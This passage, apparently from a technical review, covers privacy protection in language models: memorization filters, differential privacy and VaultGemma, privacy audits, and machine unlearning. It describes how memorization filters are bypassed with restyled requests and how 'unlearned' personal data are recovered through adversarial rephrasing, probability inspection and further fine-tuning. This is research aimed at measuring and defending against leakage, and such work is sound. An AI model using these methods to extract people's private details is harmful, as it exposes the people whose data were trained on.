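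The filter prevents exact copying of anything on its list, but the models still produced recognizable copies with small changes to spelling, punctuation or spacing. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, whose filter blocked matches of roughly 150 characters. Asking for well-known code in a slightly different style got past it. In models without a filter, including near-copies raised the count of memorized passages by up to a factor of two.

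Phone numbers can pass through such a filter unchanged. If a number takes four tokens and the model puts it in a new sentence, the output may not contain any ten-token sequence from the training data. A list limited to repeated text will also omit a number that appeared only once. And people who download an open model can run it without the developer's filter.

### Testing whether the cleaning worked

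The amount of text removed does not show how much safer anyone is. A tenfold drop in how much training text a model copies on average is better evidence, but most of the remaining risk could fall on a few people whose details remain on many pages.

A more convincing test would plant invented people in the raw text before cleaning. Their phone numbers would appear on one, four, 16 or more unrelated pages, in varied wording and with both common and uncommon names. The developer would then clean the text, train the model as usual and compare the exposure of the planted numbers with that of random numbers kept out of the data. If the cleaning had worked, the planted numbers would rank no higher than the random ones, even for the people with the most copies. The test would also catch details the detectors had missed, without anyone reading through the collection. It would be expensive at commercial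 scale, and a good result would apply only to the kinds of details and pages planted.

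## Training with differential privacy

Removing duplicates and personal details lowers the risk of disclosure by an amount nobody knows in advance. Differential privacy sets a limit before training starts that holds whatever the text contains and whatever an attacker already knows. Developers enforce the limit by adding randomness to training, so that any finished model would have been nearly as likely without any given record.

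### The definition

A training method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. S can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as the model completing a woman's name with her phone number. ε (epsilon) sets a cap on the ratio between the probability of that outcome with her record and without it. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the cap. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

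Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the training data. Ignoring δ, nothing the attacker sees can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so even odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, and the attacker's confidence to at most

$$\frac{e^{2}}{1+e^{2}}\approx 88\%$$

At ε = 2, an attacker who starts out 1% confident that a person's record was in the training data can become at most 7% confident. For an attacker who starts at 50%, the limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, so ε = 8 barely limits membership inference.

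Differential privacy protects long secrets much better than short ones. At ε = 2, including a random ten-digit phone number in one training record can raise the model's chance of producing it in a single attempt from one in ten billion to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ. A secret with only two possible values, such as whether someone has a certain disease, lacks this protection because an attacker already has a good chance of guessing it. Inferences that would work without a person's record, such as a smoker's raised risk of cancer, remain possible at any ε.

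### When several records concern one person

If a person's details appear in k records, removing that person means removing all k, and each removal can change the probabilities by another factor of e^ε. The guarantee becomes

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

The table below applies this to the phone number at ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the values for VaultGemma, a language model described later. The middle column leaves out δ.

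| Records with the number | Highest confidence in membership, from even odds | Highest chance of producing the number in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1 in 160 million |
| 5 | 99.995% | 1 in 390,000 |
| 7 | 99.9999% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | Nearly 100% | No limit |

These are upper limits, and a closer analysis of a particular training method can sometimes lower them. Actual leakage may also be far lower. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on canaries planted up to 100 times. Ordinarily trained models revealed the secrets in canaries planted 10 or 100 times, while privately trained models revealed none. But by the formula above, training at ε = 2 guarantees no protection to someone whose number appears on 50 pages.

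### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, software computes a gradient for each batch of text, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more probable. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes how each step uses the gradients:

1. The software picks a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
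2. It computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.6 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size.
4. It moves the weights in the resulting direction.

As a formula, the direction at step t is

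$$\tilde g_t=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{x\in \mathcal{B}_t}\frac{g_t(x)}{\max\left(1,\lVert g_t(x)\rVert/C\right)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

where g_t(x) is the gradient for record x, B is the batch size, and σ, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit. Every step reveals a little about the records in its batch. A program called a privacy accountant adds up these losses over the whole run and reports the total ε for a chosen δ. In practice, developers usually choose ε first and let the accountant find the σ they need.

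Google trained VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025, with a σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With C = 1, a single sequence can shift the sum by at most 1, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.61. Someone who saw that one step, and knew that the sequence might be in the batch, would have a fair chance of detecting it. Much of the protection therefore comes from choosing batches at random, so that an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given sequence. Google trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence took part in only about four of the 100,000 steps.

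Memorizing a random string requires large gradients in a direction that no other text supports. Clipping limits the size of those gradients, and the added noise hides them. The model can still learn a rule of grammar, because 100,000 sequences in the same batch may contribute gradients that support it, while the amount of noise stays the same.

The same mechanism also reduces accuracy. The noise affects every weight, so its total size grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights and σ = 0.61, the noise has a length of about 19,000, compared with at most 1 for any single sequence's clipped gradient. Only very large batches can outweigh it. Clipping also shrinks the gradients of unusual text the most, because they tend to be the longest. The method treats an obscure fact exactly like a private phone number, so it suppresses both, as we would expect from Feldman's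 argument about rare examples.

### How much data and computing it takes

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise. The paper used the results to predict the lowest loss a developer could reach with a given ε, amount of computing and number of people contributing text. A model with a loss of 3.73 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 2%, and one with a loss of 1.36 gives it about 26%.

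The table shows the predicted loss at roughly the point where more computing stops helping.

| People contributing text | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Training on data from ten times as many people helps about as much as allowing an ε 16 times larger. Privacy therefore reduces model quality least for companies with enormous numbers of users. A hospital with 100,000 patients could not train a useful model from scratch at any ε in the table.

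More computation can keep improving an ordinary model, but it soon stops helping one trained with differential privacy. For 10 million people and ε = 1, the limit is a model of only 17 million parameters. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. Private models also need between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, while the usual advice for ordinary models is about 20. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a developer could train a billion-parameter model optimally with text from a billion people, at an ε of about 10.

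Part of this is extrapolated from experiments with batches of 1,024 texts to batches hundreds of times larger. When the researchers tested the assumption behind the extrapolation, smaller batches sometimes gave better results than larger ones at the same relative noise, and the researchers could not explain why. But Google used a refined version of the method to plan VaultGemma, and the finished model's loss was within 1% of the prediction.

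### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same data as its earlier Gemma 2, using 2,048 of its own AI chips. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens during training, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter.

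The value of δ is less strict than it looks. A method that published each sequence in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and with 12.7 billion sequences it would publish 1.4 of them on average. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, because its noise makes a privacy loss less likely the larger it is.

Google ran the standard extraction test for memorization on about a million samples of the training data. It also counted a continuation as approximately memorized if up to 10% of it was wrong. Google detected memorization in every earlier Gemma model but none, exact or approximate, in VaultGemma.

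The scores below show how much this reduced the model's accuracy. They are percentages of correct answers, taken from the technical report and from the description that Google published with the model.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
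| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma did slightly better than GPT-2 on two of these tests, clearly better on TriviaQA, and worse on the other three. Google concludes that private training now produces models comparable to ordinary ones from about five years earlier, though GPT-2 dates from 2019, which is closer to six. VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 in general knowledge, which depends on facts that each appear in relatively few texts.

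In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used another model to check each claim against the real articles. On AI topics, the real articles supported 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 49.4% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data as VaultGemma but twice its size. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and GPT-2 39.1%, even though the articles were newer than GPT-2. VaultGemma wrote false statements in place of facts it had failed to learn, and a false statement about a real person can also harm that person.

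In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, repeating each up to 60 times per pass through the data for 15 passes. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times. This threshold should not be applied to VaultGemma, because the experiment had only 30 facts and so little text to outweigh the noise. VaultGemma trained on billions of sequences and can answer some trivia questions.

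No larger language model pretrained with differential privacy appears to have been released since. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September 2026. The comparison with GPT-2 understates the present gap because it covers only small models. The most widely used ordinary models are far larger and have kept improving.

### A sequence is not a person

In a census, each person is supposed to have one record, so a privacy guarantee for each record also covers each person. The Census Bureau could rely on this when it designed its 2020 noise system. Text from the web has no natural unit that corresponds to one person.

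VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, whose boundaries have little to do with people or even documents. Google's software packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across many. It also drew some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. At ε = 2, the table above gives a ceiling of one in 7,100 for a phone number on a single page drawn seven times, compared with one in 1.2 billion if the page is drawn once.

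In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". They acknowledge that the model can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain it.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested the second half of that statement by running the standard extraction test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile.

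| Model | Exact continuations |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. So VaultGemma copied repeated text about 30% less than Gemma 2, but some of that reduction may be due to its smaller size rather than differential privacy.

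The rates are uncertain because Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that Google had trained on these passages, and they ran no matched comparison on unseen text. But in one of their examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters that software uses to identify files, and produced the second half. This is hard to explain as prediction, because guessing 20 such characters would take more than 10²³ attempts on average.

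Diwan and colleagues also asked for personal details with prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". In 2 of 200 queries, they could match the answer to a real person. One of these answers matched a council employee and gave the right employer and a working email address. The 1% rate is not very informative because there were only 60 different prompts and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so some of the 200 answers must have been repeats. The council employee's details may also be on many public pages.

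Google's own test is consistent with this. A million samples from 12.7 billion sequences will contain mostly text with few copies, which is the text the guarantee covers. Even if the samples were perfectly random, finding no memorized sequences among them would be compatible with about 38,000 in the full set.

### Guarantees for users

A developer can choose to protect a larger unit than a single example. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, warns that protecting each example separately may let a model memorize what one user's examples have in common, such as a bank account number. It recommends protecting all of a user's data together whenever possible.

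Developers can provide user-level guarantees in two main ways. They can cap the number of records per user and divide the privacy budget among them, so that a user with ten records gets ε = 2 overall if each record gets ε = 0.2. They can also sample users instead of records and clip each user's combined gradient, so that the guarantee applies to each user rather than each record. Lynn Chua and colleagues, and separately Zachary Charles and colleagues, studied fine-tuning with user-level guarantees in 2024.

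Protecting each user rather than each email leaves fewer units. Suppose a company has 10 million emails from 100,000 users. In McKenna and colleagues' predictions for ε = 4, going from 10 million units to 100,000 raises the loss from 2.81 to 6.65, which turns a weak model into a nearly useless one. The comparison is rough because the predictions assume that each user can supply unlimited text, but it suggests why developers often prefer the smaller unit.

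An email also concerns more than one user. If the developer attributes it only to the sender, the guarantee does not cover the recipients, who may have quoted it in their replies. *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies private training on examples that belong to several users at once.

Even a user-level guarantee would not protect people who are written about, because it covers only the account holders who supplied the data. If a thousand users complain about the same landlord, removing any one of them leaves 999 descriptions of the landlord in place. To protect people like the landlord, the developer would have to find every text about each person and treat those texts as one unit. That requires recognizing people by name across the whole collection, which the detection tools already do unreliably. Protecting someone mentioned in thousands of texts would also take so much noise that the model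 would learn very little.

Developers have no practical way to offer a per-person guarantee for web text, because nobody knows which pages concern the same person. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level privacy would be better where data clearly belong to users, but that sequence-level privacy was the natural choice for their data mixture.

### Private fine-tuning and the data that came before

Because private pretraining is demanding, most work uses DP-SGD only to fine-tune a model on sensitive data after ordinary pretraining. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk by Sinha (June 2026), presented this approach for companies adapting a model to their own records, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applied it to a tool that suggests code. The model learns the language during pretraining, so it only has to learn the specifics of the task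 from the private data.

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected in 2022 to pretraining a model on web data without differential privacy and applying it only during fine-tuning. People whose details are on the web did not necessarily agree to have a model trained on them, and private fine-tuning does not protect them. Calling the result a private model could also mislead the public. The VaultGemma report repeats the objection and adds that fine-tuning does not erase what the base model has memorized, which is especially dangerous when anyone can download the weights.

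Sinha answers by defining the threat narrowly, as the extraction of a particular fine-tuning dataset. This seems fair, within limits. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes that have never left its computers, the guarantee gives patients real protection by limiting what the model can reveal about each note, no matter how the base model was made. But the base model's weights may still contain the same patients' phone numbers, and the hospital should not tell them otherwise.

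A developer could also start from VaultGemma and fine-tune it privately, so that both pretraining and fine-tuning have a privacy guarantee. Google suggests this for health care and finance. The hospital would have to accept a much weaker model and a guarantee that applies only per sequence.

Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI that were newer than the model. Without privacy, the automatic check found support for 37.7% of what the model then wrote on those AI topics. The figure was 33.8% at ε = 16. At ε = 8 it was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% for the model before any fine-tuning, so the model apparently learned nothing useful about the new topics at that setting, although a larger dataset would probably have helped.

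### Does pretraining weaken the protection?

Tramèr and colleagues' concern also raises the possibility that a model's earlier training makes the fine-tuning data easier to detect. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on six datasets. Some came from the Pile, on which Pythia was trained, and others, such as German Wikipedia, were less similar to it. The table gives the average AUC of their strongest membership attack.

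| Fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

They conclude that data similar to the pretraining data leak more at the same ε. Whether Pythia had trained on the exact text made little difference. The effect of similarity is small and depends on the method. When the researchers fine-tuned only the model's last layer at ε = 8, similar data leaked less, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.87 for different data.

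The figures for ε = 0.1 are also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If chance decides which texts go into the training data, telling a training text from an outside text amounts to distinguishing two datasets that differ in two records, and the definition then limits the AUC to about

$$\frac{e^{2\times 0.1}}{1+e^{2\times 0.1}}\approx 0.55$$

Marek and colleagues report average attack AUCs above 0.6 and individual results as high as 0.80. Either the training did not provide the guaranteed privacy, or the attack detected something other than membership, such as a difference between the member and non-member texts. A simpler attack in the same study had an AUC of about 0.51 at ε = 0.1. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence about which data or methods are safest.

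### Comparing the proven limit with measured leakage

An audit turns the definition around. The researcher trains a model many times, sometimes with a canary and sometimes without it, and measures how often an attack correctly detects the canary (TPR) and how often it wrongly claims to (FPR). The true ε must then be at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If an attack detects the canary in 50% of the models trained on it and falsely detects it in 5% of the others, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. This result would disprove a developer's claim that ε = 1. Repeated training is expensive, so newer methods insert many canaries at once and compute the statistics from a single training run, as *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes.

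The audits show that, in the worst case, the real privacy loss is close to the proven limit. This matters because developers often accept an ε of 8 or more to keep their models accurate, hoping that the real figure is much lower. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proven ε. The first of these gave the attacker unrealistic powers, such as choosing the canary's gradient directly, but later ones came close even when the attacker saw only the finished model.

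Ordinary canaries reveal much less. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an audit of a small image model fine-tuned at ε = 8 could show only that ε was at least 0.48 when the canaries were random images. Canaries designed for auditing gave lower bounds several times higher under the better of two auditing methods. Most tight audits are also of image models. Auditors have less experience designing canaries for language models, and *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) simply used tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

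In the Google study *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails with clipping and very little noise, less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's σ. They measured leakage with μ. An attacker's task is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a value came from when their centres are μ standard deviations apart. The proven limit on μ was about 9,300, or 443 under more realistic assumptions, either of which would allow perfect detection. Yet adding the noise brought measured leakage below 1.35 for every standard kind of canary. At 1.35, an attack detects 75% of canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of texts that weren't in the training data.

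Mitchell and colleagues also tested unusual but plausible emails written by a language model, and several sets of these remained above the threshold. A developer who had not run this test might have called the model safe. Very light noise evidently reduces memorization a good deal, but without a meaningful proven limit, the developer is relying on nobody finding a canary that reveals more of it.

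Modi and colleagues built a filter that drops suspicious records during training. It leaves the proven ε unchanged but brings the audited value close to zero. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the filtered method is more private or that current audits cannot detect what it leaks.

### The same ε, different leakage

Two models with the same privacy guarantee can also reveal very different amounts of their training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on profiles of invented authors. They varied only the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise each time to keep ε and δ the same, and compared only models that had learned the task well. At ε = 8, some models correctly named an author's genre more than 80% of the time, while others rarely did.

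This doesn't violate the guarantee, because at ε = 8 the bound is loose enough to allow both results. In that experiment, the researchers had also used paraphrases to make the dataset four times larger, so each author's genre appeared in at least four records. The combined ε for those records is at least 32, which rules out almost nothing. The differences between models shrank as ε fell, so a small ε for the right privacy unit would make unexpected results less likely.

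Hu and colleagues found that larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more leakage. Developers normally tune these settings for accuracy at a fixed ε, and the study suggests that this often sacrifices some actual privacy. Because models with the same ε can leak different amounts, ε is also a poor basis for certification. A regulator might test a model with ε = 8, find that it reveals little, and approve that value for everyone. Another developer could then meet the standard, or even a stricter one, with a model that reveals far more.

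## Unlearning after training

A person may not discover that a model can produce their phone number until after the developer has finished training it. By then, cleaning the data or adding noise can help only future models. Unlearning changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Much of the early research aimed to help developers comply with the right to erasure in European data protection law.

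### Three aims under one name

Consider again the woman whose phone number appears on 50 unrelated web pages, one of which is a club's contact list. If she complains, the developer could try to do any of these:

- Remove the influence of the contact list. The model should behave as if it had trained on everything else, so it may still produce her number, which is on 49 other pages.
- Remove knowledge of the number. The model should behave as if it had trained on none of the 50 pages.
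- Stop the output. The model should refuse to give the number, or a filter should block it, whatever the weights contain.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of specific records and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour, of which those records are only examples.

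Untraining has an established definition. Let D be the training data, S the records to remove, A the training method and U the method that modifies the finished model. For any set R of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

and the inequality must also hold with the two models swapped. This is the leave-one-out test with a tolerance, written in the same form as differential privacy. A model trained with differential privacy already satisfies it for any single record, at the same ε and δ, even if the developer does nothing.

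A model can meet this definition and still answer questions about the removed records correctly. If a developer removes one copy of a nursery rhyme and retrains, the new model can still recite the rhyme, and a correctly untrained model should be able to as well. Triantafillou and colleagues class the removal of a user's data for privacy as untraining. That suits an account holder whose messages are all in one place. For the woman with 50 pages, untraining removes her number from the model only if the developer finds and removes every page that contains it.

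Stopping a model from outputting information is easier than removing that information from the model, and developers can mistake suppression for removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about which methods can satisfy the law.

### Retraining and its cost

The only straightforward way to remove a record's influence completely is to retrain the model without it, which researchers call exact unlearning. For the smaller Llama 3, that would mean processing more than 15 trillion tokens again, so a developer could not do it for every deletion request. It could handle many requests in one retraining run, but people would have to wait for it.

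In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a cheaper form. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a page then means retraining only the model whose shard contained it, at about a twentieth of the cost. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, a serious handicap for language models, which need a great deal of text. The saving also disappears for someone whose details are widely copied. If 50 pages fall into 20 shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

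$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{50}\right)\approx 18.5$$

### Approximate methods

Most research therefore starts from the finished weights and adjusts them. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, moving the weights in the direction that makes the unwanted text less probable. Nothing in the method says when to stop, because a text can always become less probable, and going too far damages the model's other abilities. Developers usually add a second term that preserves performance on text they want to keep:

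$$J(\theta)=-\,\text{loss on text to forget}+\lambda\cdot\text{loss on text to keep}$$

The software adjusts the weights θ to make J small, and λ sets how much the second goal counts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, weakens the push as it takes effect. Let r be the probability of the unwanted text under the current model divided by its probability under the original. NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by

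$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, r and w are both 1. With β = 0.1, w falls to about 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less probable than before, so the model is much less likely to collapse.

Some other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the intermediate values the model computes when it processes the unwanted text. Knowledge editing involves looking for the weights that link a subject to a fact, such as a person to a home town, and changing that link. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that an edit supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remaining traces of the old fact. Other methods add instructions to the prompt or correct the output probabilities without changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights still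 has the original model.

No method that sees only the finished model and the records to delete can always succeed. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove this with simple learning methods. For example, a method that keeps only the smallest number in its data produces the model "3" from both {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. After someone deletes the 3, the correct answer is 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but the model doesn't show which dataset produced it. To handle such requests, it would have to retain more about its training data, which would weaken privacy. The developer can avoid this by keeping the training data and using it for deletions. The proofs do not cover language models directly, but basic gradient ascent also uses only the model and the text to forget.

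### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget two, ten or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can also train a comparison model on data that never mentions them.

The main TOFU score, Forget Quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the comparison model differ in how they rate right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means that the test found no clear difference. It does not show that the models are alike, especially when only two authors are forgotten, because the test then uses only 40 questions.

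MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and books. It checks whether the model still reproduces the removed text, answers questions about it or shows signs of having trained on it. It also checks whether the model keeps its remaining abilities and handles large removals and repeated requests.

These tests mostly consist of direct questions, so a model that has learned to avoid a question can pass while its weights still hold the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that exact unlearning requires the whole distribution of possible models to match that of retrained ones. Agreement on a fixed list of prompts cannot establish this.

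### Asking in other ways

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They used four methods to make it forget two TOFU authors, then had another model ask the 40 questions about those authors in eight adversarial styles. An automated judge compared each response with the correct answer.

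| Method | Forget Quality | Responses judged to leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The highest figure, 84.3%, is the share of responses that the judge scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of forgotten facts that the attack recovered. The judge also made mistakes. It gave 0.739 to a response that called an author's parents an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten selected responses agreed with the judge on seven.

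The study also did not test the adversarial questions on a model that had never trained on the authors. In its main example, the model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the surname. Another correct answer, that the same author won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, is much harder to guess. The models clearly retained some of the facts, but without a matched comparison we cannot tell how many.

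### Private details hidden in the probabilities

Hu, Tian and colleagues did include such a comparison in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and nine-digit social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models could recite all these details. They then tried five unlearning methods and examined the probabilities that the unlearned models gave to possible answers. An outsider could examine these probabilities only with an open model or a service that reveals them.

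After unlearning with one form of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, which earned it a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers still recovered about 97% of the postcode characters, or about 29 out of 30, in a test that covered only five people. After a model was trained to decline to answer, they recovered years of birth with an average error of about seven months.

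A model retrained without these details scored close to chance on the same test, because nothing in its training distinguished the correct postcode from any other. Gradient ascent can make the correct characters far less probable than the alternatives, which makes them stand out just as their unusually high probability did before.

NPO resisted recovery better. It suppressed the direct answers less completely, but the examination recovered little beyond those answers. A wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did, so some information remained. In general, the settings that best resisted recovery also damaged the model's other abilities the most.

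### How fine-tuning brings information back

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they cannot download. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how further training affects 19 unlearning methods. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails, then used each method to remove a fifth of the details. The table shows how many of the removed details the model output when asked directly, when the prompt included a few examples, and after further fine-tuning on 50 examples. The last column shows the score for its answers about the news articles.

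| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | News answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Never trained on the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Trained to give another answer | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

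The model that had never trained on the details produced 13% of them after fine-tuning, presumably because work email addresses follow a pattern. It can be compared fairly with the NPO model, since both had three passes through the 50 examples. The gap between them is about 44 percentage points. Gradient ascent and RMU had ten passes, so their figures may be somewhat inflated. RMU could therefore be close to the never-trained model on this test, but its news score fell by more than two-thirds.

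Removing a fifth of the details also suppressed the rest. After gradient ascent, the model gave 0.4% of the untargeted details, and fine-tuning brought back 54.7% of them. This suggests that the method mostly trained the model to avoid a kind of question. Chen and colleagues found that these side effects were strongest for details that pushed the weights in similar directions during training, and did not depend on which employees had emailed each other. Most methods mainly changed the model's final layers.

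Some methods increased leakage from the start. After the researchers trained the model on mismatched answers to cover up the real ones, direct questions extracted up to 40.7% of the details, nearly three times as many as before unlearning.

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten information even when the new data do not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter book reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. Yoon and colleagues found that such recovery depends more on the form of the sentences than on a shared topic, the factor earlier researchers had identified.

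Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget ten fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark, then tested whether it could still give their full names, which are hard to guess because they are invented. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, further training on other facts about the same authors never brought the names back, but training on questions that asked for different authors' names restored them within a few steps. A company could therefore accidentally undo an earlier deletion while adapting a model to an ordinary task. Rewording the text in many ways before unlearning it made such recovery much less likely.

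### Comparing the model before and after

Developers often keep old versions of a model so they can audit it or reverse a change, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Someone with the versions from before and after unlearning can compare them to look for what changed. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs deleted texts this way without prior knowledge of what they contained.

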